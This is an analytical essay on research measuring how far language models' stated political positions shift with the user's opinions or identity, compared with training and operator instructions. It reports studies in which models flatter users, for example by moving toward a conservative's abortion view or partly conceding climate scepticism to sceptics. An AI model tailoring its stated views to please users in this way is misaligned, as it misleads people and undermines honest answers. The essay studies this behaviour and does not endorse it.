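# Whether a language model's stated views depend more on the user than on its training and operator instructions

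## What a stated view is and what shapes it

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one fragment at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them about abortion, taxes, religion and war. Many of the answers contain a position, which depends on how developers trained the model, the instructions of the company that runs the product, and what the user has already said. Researchers disagree about how much the user matters compared with training and company instructions. The user's influence affects whether the same product gives opposed answers to people with opposed politics or spreads the leanings of a few companies to a very large audience.

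In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) had scripted users ask six models a single question, whether Catalonia should be an independent country. The users differed only in their politics. The supporter had said earlier in the conversation that Catalonia is a nation and should have its own state. The opponent had called secession a disaster, and the undecided user heard strong arguments on both sides. Each script ran fifty times per model, and each user pressed twice for a straight answer after the first reply. Two language models scored the answers from 0 (firmly for Spanish unity) to 10 (unambiguous support for independence).

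DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers averaged 9.81 for the supporter, 3.98 for the undecided user and 1.74 for the opponent. GPT-5.5's averages followed the same order but varied less, at 6.95, 5.65 and 2.80. Grok 4.3's answers, by contrast, favoured Spanish unity for every kind of user, but it took a position 56 percent of the time with the opponent and only 5 percent with the supporter. Claude Opus 4.8 took no position in 96 percent of its answers, and Gemma 4 never took one.

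### Stated views, beliefs and behaviour

A stated view is the position a model expresses in its answer, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to a belief. The definition is deliberately limited to what the model expresses because anyone can read and score an answer, while there is no agreed method for identifying a belief from a model's internal numbers. Scorers still have to decide whether an answer contains a view. Timoneda counts an answer as a position if it presents balance as its own assessment ("I think both sides have real merit"), and as a refusal if it lists the arguments on each side without endorsing any. Scoring refusals at the midpoint would have affected the averages, making Gemma appear to have moderate opinions on Catalonia when it had expressed none.

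Behaviour is also distinct from a stated view. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define it as the model's choice among available actions, usually a call to a software tool. In their example, endorsing veganism is a stated view and picking a vegan restaurant is behaviour. The two can change at different rates. After a debate with another model, GPT-5's stated position had changed in 54.7 percent of cases and its choice of action in 40.6 percent. Claude 4 Sonnet's actions changed more often than its statements, at 40.0 percent compared with 24.9 percent. A study of models' answers to opinion questions is therefore a poor guide to what they will do with a booking system. Geng and colleagues partly attribute the gap to stated beliefs reflecting internal representations, but their experiment recorded only words and tool calls, and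 they acknowledge elsewhere that internal belief need not match either.

Their notation is still useful. If *x* is a question and *y* is an answer, *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model produces *y* when it receives only *x*. After some context *c*, such as an earlier exchange or a long document, the probability becomes *p*(*y*|*x*,*c*). The notation uses probabilities because a model normally draws its answer at random from a range of likely ones, so the same question can get different replies. Timoneda therefore ran each script fifty times and compared averages.

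The baseline is the answer a model gives when the user has signalled no position. A user signal is anything in the conversation that reveals what the user thinks or who the user is, and the stance shift is the difference between the baseline and the answer that follows such a signal. In the Catalan figures, GPT-5.5's first answers to a user who had revealed nothing averaged 6.09. The supporter moved the answer by about 0.9 points from that baseline and the opponent by about 3.3, though the comparison is rough because the figures for the scripted users pool all three replies. Most of the apparent agreement with the supporter was therefore already present in the baseline. DeepSeek has almost no baseline on this question because it refused every time an unknown user first asked. The 37 positions that such users eventually got from it averaged 3.12.

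A baseline view is not free of all influence either. In tests for *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), every model reversed its stance on at least one topic when the question was reworded, and Mistral's model did so in eleven cases. The form of a question can also hint at who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models to describe the likely author of an unsigned survey question. In 94 percent of replies, the models described a researcher, a pollster or an academic, and they often cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. Törnberg and Schimmel caution that a model's report of its own inferences is weak evidence of how it reached an answer. Still, questions meant to carry no user signal seem to carry a faint one more often than not.

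### Training, the operator and the user

The first influence is training, which sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input text into probabilities for the next fragment, or token. Timoneda describes three stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across enormous collections of text, and so picks up grammar, facts and the usual patterns of political argument. It does not yet behave like an assistant. If given a question about the capital of France, it may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany, as in a list of quiz questions.

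Instruction tuning corrects this. Developers train the model further on prompts paired with good responses. Researchers have obtained models that follow unfamiliar instructions from only about 13,000 pairs, and in one case from 1,000. The last stage is learning from preference ratings, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model generates several answers to a prompt (between four and nine in the procedure Timoneda describes), and human annotators rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings, and developers then adjust the first model's weights so that its answers score well. Some developers now have a language model supply part of the ratings.

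Political judgement enters fairly directly at this last stage, because someone has to decide what a good answer about abortion looks like. OpenAI publishes its rules as a "Model Spec" and Anthropic publishes a "constitution". Annotators apply such rules along with their own sense of what reads well. They also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, so a model's readiness to follow users comes partly from training.

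The operator is the company or developer that deploys a model in a product and writes its standing instructions. It may be the firm that trained the model, as with OpenAI and ChatGPT, or a bank that rents a model for its customer service. It steers the model mainly through the system prompt, a text placed before the conversation that tells the model, for example, to keep to banking, be brief and stay out of politics. Companies can also add classifiers that block a request before the model receives it, or filters that alter the reply afterwards. As Timoneda points out, outsiders usually cannot tell which of these steps produced a given answer. We can probably learn little about system prompts from his own experiment, because he reached the commercial models through their programming interfaces and ran the others himself, and neither route normally includes the instructions that a consumer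 app would add.

The user's messages follow the operator's system prompt in a single sequence of text. Software builds this sequence by joining the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, and adds markers that label each part as belonging to the system, the user or the assistant. The model then predicts what comes next. At each new turn, it receives the whole sequence again with the latest message at the end.

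The model learns what the markers imply during the later stages of training, when developers show it many conversations in this format in which the good reply answers the user while following the system prompt. If an operator's instruction prevails over a user's demand, it does so because training made that outcome likely. The format doesn't guarantee it the way a password protects a file. In the notation above, training determines the function *p*, while the operator and the user each supply part of *c*, which doesn't change the model's weights.

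The model's own replies are also part of *c*, which makes the user's influence a little harder to define. Timoneda fixed his users' lines in advance but could not fix the replies. In his conversations about abortion, DeepSeek's reply to a strongly conservative user's closing statement averaged 2.92 on a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, and its reply to a strongly liberal user's averaged 6.91. By the time the model was asked whether abortion should be legal, the conversation already contained the user's opinion and several paragraphs of the model's own that leaned the same way. The user set off any shift measured at that point, but some of it may have come through the model's earlier replies.

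### Who wrote the text, and where it sits

Since everything arrives in one string, the author of a passage and the channel that carries it can differ. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Fu, Meng and colleagues asked thirteen models to comment on short news items about policy, and varied what they told the models about the reader. If they gave the reader an opinion, they stated it in the first person in the user's turn. If they gave the reader a political identity, such as membership of a group of older, mostly white Republicans, they put this information about the user in the operator's channel, by describing the group in the system prompt under a heading for user context.

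If models give more weight to text in the system prompt, or read it as an instruction to act on, then some of the effect of identity measured in the comparison could come from its being placed there, and the design cannot separate the effect of identity from the effect of position. In a further set of runs, the system prompt also told the model to adopt an ideology of its own, so the same block of text both described the user and told the model how to answer.

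Fu and colleagues wrote these prompts for an experiment, and commercial products may work differently. But a product that remembers its users has to put those memories somewhere, and the system prompt is an obvious place. A note that the user votes Green and works for a charity would then reach the model through the operator's channel. Similarly, a user who pastes in a newspaper column sends the columnist's opinions through the user's channel. Sorting influences by channel alone would attribute the user's politics to the operator and the columnist's to the user. A profile of the user should therefore count as a user signal even when it appears in the system prompt.

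### Mirrors or mouthpieces

Sycophancy is agreement with a user beyond what the user's evidence or request warrants. It is not sycophantic to agree with a student who spots a mistake in a calculation, or to write a one-sided text for a user who asks for the best case for rent control. Many studies use the word more broadly. Fu and colleagues apply it to any tendency to align with the user's stated or implied views rather than a neutral or objective one. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, label a model sycophantic on a topic when it ends up endorsing a claim to a user who favours it and rejecting the claim to a user who opposes it. By that criterion, a model that gave way to a good argument is as sycophantic as one that merely flattered the user. The Catalan scripts offered the models some arguments but little evidence,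 so an eight-point gap between supporter and opponent is hard to defend as a response to reasons. But the question is still one of values, and there is no answer key to show where on the scale the model should have stayed.

Some people think an assistant mirrors whoever is speaking, while others think it carries fixed leanings from its makers. Nogueira and colleagues remark that most public discussion of this sort rests on screenshots and single conversations. Better evidence exists for both views, sometimes within one study. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ most. With no information about the asker, every model's answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the asker added one sentence claiming to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. Someone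 who ran only the first test would have concluded that the models lean left, and would have poorly predicted the answers they give a user who claims to be a conservative Republican.

The topic also affects whether a model's stated view changes with the user. When simulated users asked directly for an opinion, Nogueira and colleagues found that all nine of the larger models they tested affirmed that the Earth is roughly spherical, whichever side the user took. They call this a persona-independent position, where "persona" means the user's assumed role. When asked whether euthanasia should be legal, almost all of these models agreed with the user.

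The second impression also combines two claims, that the leaning is fixed and that the maker put it there. A position that stays the same with every kind of user supports only the first claim. The position could come from the company's written rules, but it could equally come from the annotators' preferences or from the text the model learned to predict before anyone rated its answers.

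## Three meanings of "driven more by the user"

Suppose a model tells a tenant that rent control works and tells a landlord that it doesn't. Most people would say that the user drove the answer. The broader claim that users drive a model's stated views more than its training or operator does can mean at least three things, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

The claim may mean that changing only the user changes the answer a lot, and more than changing only the system prompt or only the model does. An experimenter can test this by holding everything else fixed. It may instead mean that, in a large collection of answers, differences between users account for more of the variation than differences between models or system prompts. That result depends on which users, models and prompts are in the collection. Or the claim may be about why the user's opinion affects the answer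 at all, given that a developer could have built a model that ignored it.

### One model, three verdicts

Fu and colleagues' results for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, lead to a different conclusion under each meaning. They used language models to score every comment from -10 (far left) to +10 (far right). When the user stated an opinion without revealing an identity, Llama's comments were 10.3 points further right after a right-leaning opinion than after a left-leaning one. That was the largest gap among the thirteen models, so the user matters a great deal when influence is measured by distance.

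In the runs that instructed Llama to adopt a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona, the persona accounted for about 21 percent of the variance in the scores, more than the user's identity or the user's opinion alone. This suggests that the instruction caused more of the variation than the user did, though most of the variance came from differences between the news items.

Qwen3-32B commented on the same news items, after the same user opinions and under the same instructions, and its gap was only 1.1 points. The difference between 10.3 and 1.1 therefore almost certainly originates in how the two developers built and trained their models.

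The persona's influence also depends on what we measure. Across the five models that received personas, the persona explained up to 24.9 percent of the variance in the comments' positions, but at most 1.3 percent of the variance in how far they had moved from the baseline. The direction of movement also matters. Kimi-K2.5's answers depended on the user, but they moved away from the user's opinion, with a gap of -5.2 points.

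Averages can hide these differences. Timoneda describes three hypothetical systems that all average 5 on a ten-point abortion scale. The first refuses every question, and each refusal is scored as the midpoint. The second gives everyone the same balanced answer. The third gives liberals pro-choice answers and conservatives pro-life ones, which average to 5.

Studies that divide variance among factors can also rank those factors in opposite orders, partly because they pool different things. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona accounted for 92.3 percent of the variance in models' self-reports and the choice of model for 0.3 percent. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), the model accounted for more variance than the persona, with 10.2 percent versus 8.6 percent when the simulations mixed two models and 31.7 percent versus 5.6 percent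 when they mixed four. Neither comparison measures a user's influence, since these personas were characters for the models to play.

### What starts an answer and what sets it up

The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes helps with the question of origin. A triggering cause starts a chain of events, while a structuring cause is whatever arranged things so that the trigger has that effect. In his example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. According to the commentary *Metaphysical worries*, Dretske holds that the two kinds of cause don't compete, because they explain different things.

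Differences between users' messages explain why a model defends rent control in one conversation and attacks it in another. Training explains why a tenant's complaint leads the model to defend rent control rather than summarise the debate neutrally or argue the other side.

Timoneda's notation is similar in structure. He writes a system's political behaviour as a policy, π(*e*, *s*, *τ* | *u*, *t*), where *u* is the political identity that the system infers from the conversation and *t* is the topic. The policy determines whether the system takes a position (*e*), which position it takes (*s*) and what it conveys in other ways, such as through the phrasing of a refusal (*τ*). If the policy is the same for every *u*, the user makes no difference. In his account, the developer's rules and the model's training produce the whole policy, including any dependence on *u*. All six systems in his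 experiment accommodated users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, even Gemma, which never took a side on Catalonia. He concludes that political restraint is a policy rather than a missing capacity.

Biologists face the same problem with genes and environments. One genotype can produce a wide range of outcomes in different environments, and Memorial University's *Genes, Environment, & The Norm of Reaction* classifies such a trait as environmental because the genotype alone doesn't predict it. Yet the trait is also genetic, because the genes determine it. A model that always follows its users is in much the same position.

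Every answer is computed from the weights, so training is a structuring cause of all of them, including those that simply repeat the user's opinion. Concluding from this that training matters more would settle the question by definition, and it wouldn't refute the claim that users change answers a great deal. The distinction is more useful for working out who could change the behaviour. A user can change the next answer, but changing how the model treats users in general is up to the developer and, to some extent, the operator.

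The roles also don't line up perfectly with the three influences. A user who opens with "agree with everything I say" sets up how the model will respond to later messages, as does an operator whose system prompt tells the model to ignore users' politics. Both are structuring causes within that conversation.

### The argument for the user's dominance

Someone who thinks that the user dominates can argue as follows:

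1. User signals move a model's answers a long way.
2. Operator instructions do not prevent this.
3. Training is the same in every conversation with a model, so it cannot explain why the answers differ.
4. Therefore, the user drives the stated view.

Fu and colleagues come close to this conclusion. They call political stance "interactively and steerably vulnerable" and say it is not a fixed trait, but they don't say that the user influences it more than training does.

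Each premise has an obvious objection. User signals change the stated views of only some models, and only on some topics, which don't include the shape of the Earth. An operator's instruction can set a model's starting position even if it doesn't stop the user from shifting it. Training is constant only within a single model, and even there it determines how strongly the model responds to users.

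Even if all the premises were true, the conclusion would not follow in every sense of "driven more by the user". In a thousand conversations with the same model, system prompt and question, only the users and chance can account for differences between the answers, because we chose conversations in which nothing else varies. This would be true even if users moved the answer by only half a point. If we add conversations with a second model, training also explains some of the differences.

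Even if training cannot explain why a model's answers differ between conversations, it can still explain the answers themselves. One model could be trained to agree with everybody and another to agree with nobody. Each model's training would be the same in every conversation, yet it would determine whether a user could get the model to agree.

### The same weight, different shifts

A small calculation shows why the distance an answer moves is a poor guide to how much weight the model gives the user. If a model agrees with a claim with probability *p*, the odds of agreement are *p*/(1 - *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50 percent. Now suppose that

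log-odds of agreeing = *b* + *w*·*u*

where *b* is the model's default, *w* is the weight it gives the user, and *u* is +1 for a user who supports the claim, -1 for one who opposes it and 0 for one who has revealed nothing. To turn the result back into a probability, we use *p* = 1/(1 + e^-(*b* + *w*·*u*)).

| Default *b* | Weight *w* | Opponent | No signal | Supporter | Gap between supporter and opponent |
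|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 27% | 50% | 73% | 46 points |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 88% | 95% | 22 points |
| 4 | 1 | 95% | 98% | 99% | 4 points |
| 4 | 5 | 27% | 98% | over 99.9% | 73 points |

In the first three rows, the user has the same weight, and the odds of agreement are about 7.4 times as high for a supporter as for an opponent. But the gap in the probability of agreement falls from 46 percentage points to 4 as the default gets stronger. With a positive default, an opponent can bring agreement below one half only if *w* is larger than *b*.

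A model may tell everyone the Earth is round but follow each user's view on euthanasia, even if it gives users the same weight on both topics. It may simply have a far stronger default about the Earth. Stable answers therefore don't show that the model disregards the user on that topic, and a large shift may come more from a weak default than from an unusual readiness to agree.

The same arithmetic applies when comparing the user's influence with the operator's. Suppose a system prompt raises *b* from 0 to 4 and leaves *w* at 1. Agreement among users who reveal nothing rises from 50 to 98 percent, and the gap between supporters and opponents shrinks from 46 points to 4. The operator has reduced the user's influence on the answer, even though the user's effect in log-odds is unchanged.

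A single *w* is a simplification. On Catalonia, GPT-5.5 started not far above the middle of the scale and moved much further towards the opponent than towards the supporter. The curve is almost symmetrical there, so one weight for both users would have produced shifts of similar size. The model may give the two sides different weights.

### Prior odds and evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derive an equation of the same form from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They assume that a model's behaviour reflects either some concept *k*, such as a particular persona, or its complement, which covers everything else. After a context *c*,

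log [*p*(*k*|*c*) / *p*(not *k*|*c*)] = log [*p*(*k*) / *p*(not *k*)] + log [*p*(*c*|*k*) / *p*(*c*|not *k*)]

The first term on the right is the log prior odds, which express how strongly the model favoured *k* before the context. The second compares how probable the context is if *k* holds with how probable it is if *k* doesn't. The S-shaped function that produced the percentages in the table converts the sum into a probability. The default *b* corresponds to the first term, and *w*·*u* corresponds to the evidence in the user's words. If those words are about 2.7 times as probable when *k* holds as when it doesn't, they add 1 to the log-odds.

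For a context that consists of *N* examples, all of them consistent with *k*, Bigelow and colleagues let the evidence grow as *γN*^(1-*α*), so that each further example adds less than the one before. They also include activation steering, a technique in which researchers add a chosen set of numbers to the model's internal state while it runs. They treat this as a change to the prior odds. With steering of strength *m*, the complete model is

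log-odds = *a*·*m* + *b* + *γN*^(1-*α*)

and they estimate *a*, *b*, *γ* and *α* from the model's behaviour. If the log-odds begin well below zero, the first examples barely affect the probability. Near zero, a few more can change most of the answers, after which the curve flattens again. An experiment with a short context could therefore find almost no influence where a somewhat longer one would find a great deal.

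The model rests on strong assumptions. It allows only two possibilities, which suits yes-or-no questions but doesn't account for refusals like Claude's on Catalonia. It also equates the probability of an answer with the language model's "belief" in the concept, and it describes averages better than individual answers. Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to fairly small language models, mostly with contexts made up of sample questions and answers in a persona's voice. A user who says "I'm a socialist" hasn't supplied a sample of how the language model should answer. Applying the equation to users' opinions assumes that a language model treats them as the same sort of evidence as sample answers.

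The effects are also additive only in log-odds. In percentage points, the user's effect depends on the default, as the table shows, so the two interact. Two researchers could therefore look at the same answers and disagree about whether the operator's instructions alter the user's influence, because one works in log-odds and the other in percentage points.

### Persuasion and susceptibility

An alternative is to measure influence without assuming how the model combines its default with the context. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, do this by comparing whole distributions of answers. For a question *x* and a context *c*, they define the persuasion score as

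*ψ*(*c*,*x*) = Σ *p*(*y*|*x*,*c*) log [*p*(*y*|*x*,*c*) / *r*(*y*|*x*)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers *y*, and *r*(*y*|*x*) is the probability of the answer averaged over all the contexts that might precede the question. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Its unit is the nat, and it is zero when the context makes no difference.

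The susceptibility score belongs to the question. It is the average persuasion score over contexts:

*χ*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*c*) *ψ*(*c*,*x*)

where this sum runs over contexts and *p*(*c*) is how often each one occurs. Provided that these frequencies don't depend on the question, the score equals the mutual information between context and answer. In plainer terms, it is the average reduction in our uncertainty about the answer when we learn the context.

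In the log-odds example, with supporters and opponents equally common and *w* = 1, susceptibility is about 0.11 nats when *b* = 0 and about 0.009 when *b* = 4. The user's weight, *w*, is the same in both cases, so the score reflects how much the answers change in practice rather than the value of *w*.

The example also shows the difference between distance and variation within a single model. With *b* = 0, changing the user moves agreement by 46 points, but learning which user is asking removes only 16 percent of our initial 0.69 nats of uncertainty about the answer. The rest remains because the model still draws its answer at random.

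Du and colleagues compare the model's answers with *r*(*y*|*x*), an average over contexts, rather than with its baseline, the answer it gives without context. In a study of user influence, *r*(*y*|*x*) would be the average answer across the users in the sample, which can differ from the baseline. If the sample contained only identical supporters, susceptibility would be zero even if each had moved the model a long way from its baseline. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the contexts they sampled. They also used factual questions, such as a country's official language, and approximated each answer by its first token, which is workable for a one-word fact but poor for a paragraph about abortion.

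The persuasion score also doesn't show which way the answers moved. With *b* = 0, the supporter and the opponent both score 0.11 nats, although one raised the probability of agreement and the other lowered it. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a targeted score that does. The researcher chooses a target, such as full agreement, measures how far the model's answers are from it without the context, and subtracts the distance with the context. In the simplest version, the result is the change in the probability of the target answer, which is +23 points for the supporter and -23 for the opponent.

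Nguyen and colleagues also let the researcher decide how far apart two answers are, so a move from 2 to 4 can count for more than a move from 2 to 3. They compare the answer with and without the context, which makes their score closer to a stance shift than the persuasion score is. If the target is the user's own opinion, Kimi-K2.5's tendency to move away from users would produce a negative number, whereas under the persuasion score it would simply count as influence.

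## How far a user's opinion or identity moves the answer

Tests for sycophancy go back at least to 2022, when Perez and colleagues used language models to write test questions for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. One behaviour they identified was a tendency to repeat the user's stated opinion. Later experiments have presented the user through anything from a single sentence of self-description to a long conversation, which explains some of the disagreement in their results.

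### Opinions and labels

A user can reveal a political position by arguing for it, or just by belonging to a group that usually holds it. Fu and colleagues tested these signals separately. They used 450 policy questions on the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. For every question, GPT-4.1 wrote a short news item with evidence for both sides. In one, a city raises its minimum wage, low-wage workers earn 20 percent more, and 12 percent of small businesses move to neighbouring areas within a year.

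Thirteen models commented on each item when given no information about the user, a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion from the user, or both the description and the opinion. The groups were the nine in the Pew Research Center's 2021 typology of the American public, which runs from the Progressive Left to Faith and Flag Conservatives. In the opinion-only versions, the user argued strongly for one side without hinting at who they were. There were thirty versions of each item, and each model produced 13,500 comments. Three language models scored the comments, and two of them were also among the models tested.

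When the user gave only an identity label and no opinion on the issue, all thirteen models moved toward that group's typical position. The gap between right-leaning and left-leaning labels was 15.8 points for Kimi-K2.5 and 14.4 for GLM-4.7, but only 4.6 for Llama-3.3-70B and 4.0 for Mistral Small 3.2. When the user stated an opinion, the order nearly reversed, with Llama's gap rising to 10.3 points and Mistral's to 8.3, while Kimi moved away from the user's opinion.

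Across the thirteen models Fu and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between susceptibility to opinions and susceptibility to labels was -0.76, meaning that models that followed labels closely tended to follow opinions less than most. Fu and colleagues conclude that one doesn't necessarily predict the other, but in this sample it did, inversely. Thirteen models are too few to show that the pattern holds generally. Still, a test that used only opinions would not have shown how readily Kimi followed labels.

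To follow a label, a model also has to associate the group with a position on, say, air quality rules, and then move toward that position, whereas an opinion supplies the position and arguments for it. This difference explains how a model could respond to one and not the other, but not why susceptibility to one should rise as susceptibility to the other falls.

One possible reason is that the labels were in the system prompt and the opinions were in the user's message. In a small check on thirty news items, Fu and colleagues moved Qwen's labels into the user's message and Llama's opinions into the system prompt. Both signals still had a significant effect, so placement can't be the whole explanation. But the check covered only two models, and a signal's effect can be significant in both places while being much stronger in one.

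The prompt's wording may also have contributed to the label effect. When a label was included, the system prompt described the task as "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below". A model could treat this as a request to write for such a reader, and some comments may even have spoken for the group. In six models, the label furthest to the right, Faith and Flag Conservatives, produced a smaller rightward shift than Committed Conservatives. Fu and colleagues noticed that the affected comments had become more detached, discussing the group from the outside, which didn't happen with Committed Conservatives. Some of the label effect may therefore be closer to impersonating the group than to flattering the user.

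Users probably find a shift caused by a label harder to notice. The judges flagged 18 percent of comments at baseline for treating one position as the only defensible one, compared with 30 percent with a label and 38 percent with an opinion. The share of comments that left out one side's facts rose from 9 percent at baseline to 20 percent with a label and 28 percent with an opinion.

### When the user gives both

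With both a label and an opinion, the average stance shift was 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model. The shifts from each signal alone totaled 6.6 to 10.5 points. The combined shift was generally close to the larger of the two separate shifts.

Some of this shortfall follows from how the averages work. If a conservative user argues for a left-wing policy, the label and the opinion push the answer in opposite directions and partly cancel out. The averages also ignore the direction of each shift, so random differences between two comments count as movement, and adding two averages counts that movement twice. Cases in which the label and the opinion agreed are more informative. The average shift in those cases was 5.4 to 6.4 points, compared with 3.9 to 5.0 when they conflicted, but it was still smaller than the sum of the two separate averages.

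Fu and colleagues don't test what causes this result. The label and the opinion may carry some of the same information, since a conservative opinion on taxes adds little once the model has been told that the user is a committed conservative. The result could also arise because agreement can't exceed 100 percent. For example, if the model initially agrees with a claim 50 percent of the time, and the label and the opinion each add 2 to the log-odds of agreement, either one alone raises agreement to 88 percent, a gain of 38 points. Together they raise it to 98 percent, a gain of 48 points rather than 76.

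Some models followed the user's political label even when it conflicted with the user's opinion. When a user labeled a Committed Conservative made a left-leaning argument, Kimi moved 6.9 points to the right and GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.8. Kimi's shift is less surprising because it also moved away from unlabeled opinions.

The texts themselves may also be partly responsible. For users with a label, GPT-4.1 wrote the opinions in the voice of each group, including opinions the group would rarely hold, and it sometimes failed. One published example, meant to be a right-leaning view of family leave from a member of the Outsider Left, ends by calling for paid leave to be a right. The judges also agreed with each other less when users gave both signals. On a sample of 100 of these comments, the panel's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.63, which supports the general direction of the results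 more than the exact figures.

### Who gets an answer

Fu and colleagues almost always got the comments they asked for. But an assistant may decline to say whether abortion should be legal, and whether it declines can depend on who is asking. Timoneda therefore measured refusal as a separate outcome. He ran 7,500 conversations with six systems about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control with nothing at stake, whether pineapple belongs on pizza. He assigned the user's politics at random and registered his scripts, scoring methods and main comparisons before collecting the data, which made it harder to pick a favorable analysis afterwards.

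On abortion, the users fell into five groups, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, plus a sixth that revealed nothing. None of them named a party. Over seven messages, they greeted the assistant, explained why the subject was on their mind, gave their views and thanked it before asking whether abortion should be legal. The scale runs from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

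Timoneda calculates the average positions from the answers users received and reports the refusals separately. Discarding the refusals would have hidden that some users got an answer and others didn't.

| System | Answers refused | Answers used for the shift | Shift toward the user per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 649 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 178 | 1.53 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 135 | 0.43 |
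| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 122 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 65 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 0 | none |

GPT-5.5 answered almost everyone. Its average position was 6.79 for users who had revealed nothing, 8.40 for strong liberals and 4.82 for strong conservatives. The average for strong conservatives combines roughly equal numbers of liberal, neutral and conservative answers, so it does not reflect a consistently moderate position. DeepSeek usually refused. When it answered, it gave liberal answers to everyone except strong conservatives. Its answers to them averaged 0.09, close to a total ban. Grok's averages ranged from 4.05 for strong liberals to 0.07 for strong conservatives.

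The user's politics mainly affected whether Claude took a position at all. It took one in 35 percent of its answers to strong conservatives and 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Some of the positions it gave strong conservatives were liberal and others were conservative. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral instead refused conservatives somewhat more often than liberals.

High refusal rates also make the shifts harder to interpret. Suppose a model would give every user the same mix of liberal and conservative answers, but is more likely to refuse when its answer would contradict the user. The remaining answers would lean toward the user's politics.

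Timoneda tests how much refusals could affect the result by replacing each one with whichever extreme score most weakens it. On abortion, only GPT-5.5's shift remains, at no less than 0.32 points per step. The test is deliberately harsh, since it assumes that DeepSeek would have given hundreds of extreme answers against the user's side. A milder test assumes only that a user's politics can make a system more willing to answer or less willing, but not both. Under that assumption, every shift on abortion except Claude's holds.

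A model can refuse to state its view after already agreeing somewhat with the user. Gemma refused all 900 direct requests for its view on abortion, but its earlier replies to a strong liberal's third statement of opinion averaged 7.03, on a scale where 5 means no lean.

After the abortion questions, the same users asked whether people should have free access to guns, which they hadn't mentioned before. The systems could already place these users on a scale from conservative to liberal, but only Grok's answers about guns followed the users' politics. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, every model applied the label to issues on which the user had expressed no view. The two experiments mostly used different models. A written profile of the user, with a request for an analysis for that user, is also a much broader hint than a few opinions about abortion.

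### Topics with a settled answer

On pizza, where every system followed the user, Claude's answers averaged 4.5 for people who disliked pineapple and 8.2 for people who liked it.

On climate change, a score of 10 represents the view that warming is serious and caused by humans. The average scores of GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral each differed by less than 0.2 points between users who were strong sceptics and users who strongly accepted the evidence. On Nazism, Timoneda compared answers to a user sympathetic to Nazism with answers to a neutral one. All six systems condemned Nazism in both cases, with averages of at least 9.6 on a scale where 10 means unambiguous condemnation.

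Timoneda counts five systems as keeping the same position on both topics regardless of the user, with Grok as the exception. Gemma is one of the five only if we ignore its refusals. It took a position in just over half of its answers to climate sceptics and in at least 96 percent of its answers to other users. Gemma would therefore state the scientific consensus less often to a sceptic than to someone who already accepted it.

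Grok did answer sceptics, but its average for strong sceptics was 6.78, down from 9.64 for users who had revealed nothing. In most of its answers to sceptics, Grok accepted that humans cause climate change but played down its severity, and in about a quarter it took the sceptic's side outright. Its average was also lower for users who strongly accepted the evidence, at 8.35, so agreement with the user can't explain all of the decline. Part of it may come from the long conversation before the question.

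Timoneda attributes the contrast between pizza and Nazism to developers' policies, but a strong default on Nazism could also produce it, and his experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Toward the model's own side or against it

Törnberg and Schimmel found that conservative users move models much further than progressive ones. In their survey experiment, 70–77 percent of the models' answers were initially closer to those of Democrats. That share fell to 14–43 percent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93 percent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. They also measured the distance between the models' answers and the distribution of each party's answers. By this measure, the shift toward the conservative was eight times as large as the shift toward the progressive, and all six models shifted more toward the conservative.

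The ratio depends heavily on the measure. At the midpoint of each percentage range, the conservative user moved the answers by about 45 percentage points and the progressive user by about 15, a ratio of three. In log-odds, these shifts are about 1.9 and 1.1, a ratio of less than two. This calculation is rough because the percentages are shares of questions rather than probabilities of a given answer. But it suggests that much of the asymmetry arises because models that already lean left have little room to move further left.

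Törnberg and Schimmel offer a related explanation. In a follow-up on 30 questions, they asked the models which answer the asker would like to hear. The models picked the option Democrats prefer 75 percent of the time when given no information about the asker, 87 percent for the progressive and 19 percent for the conservative. The baseline answers may therefore already be partly tailored to a presumed progressive. If so, telling the models that the asker is progressive would change their answers little.

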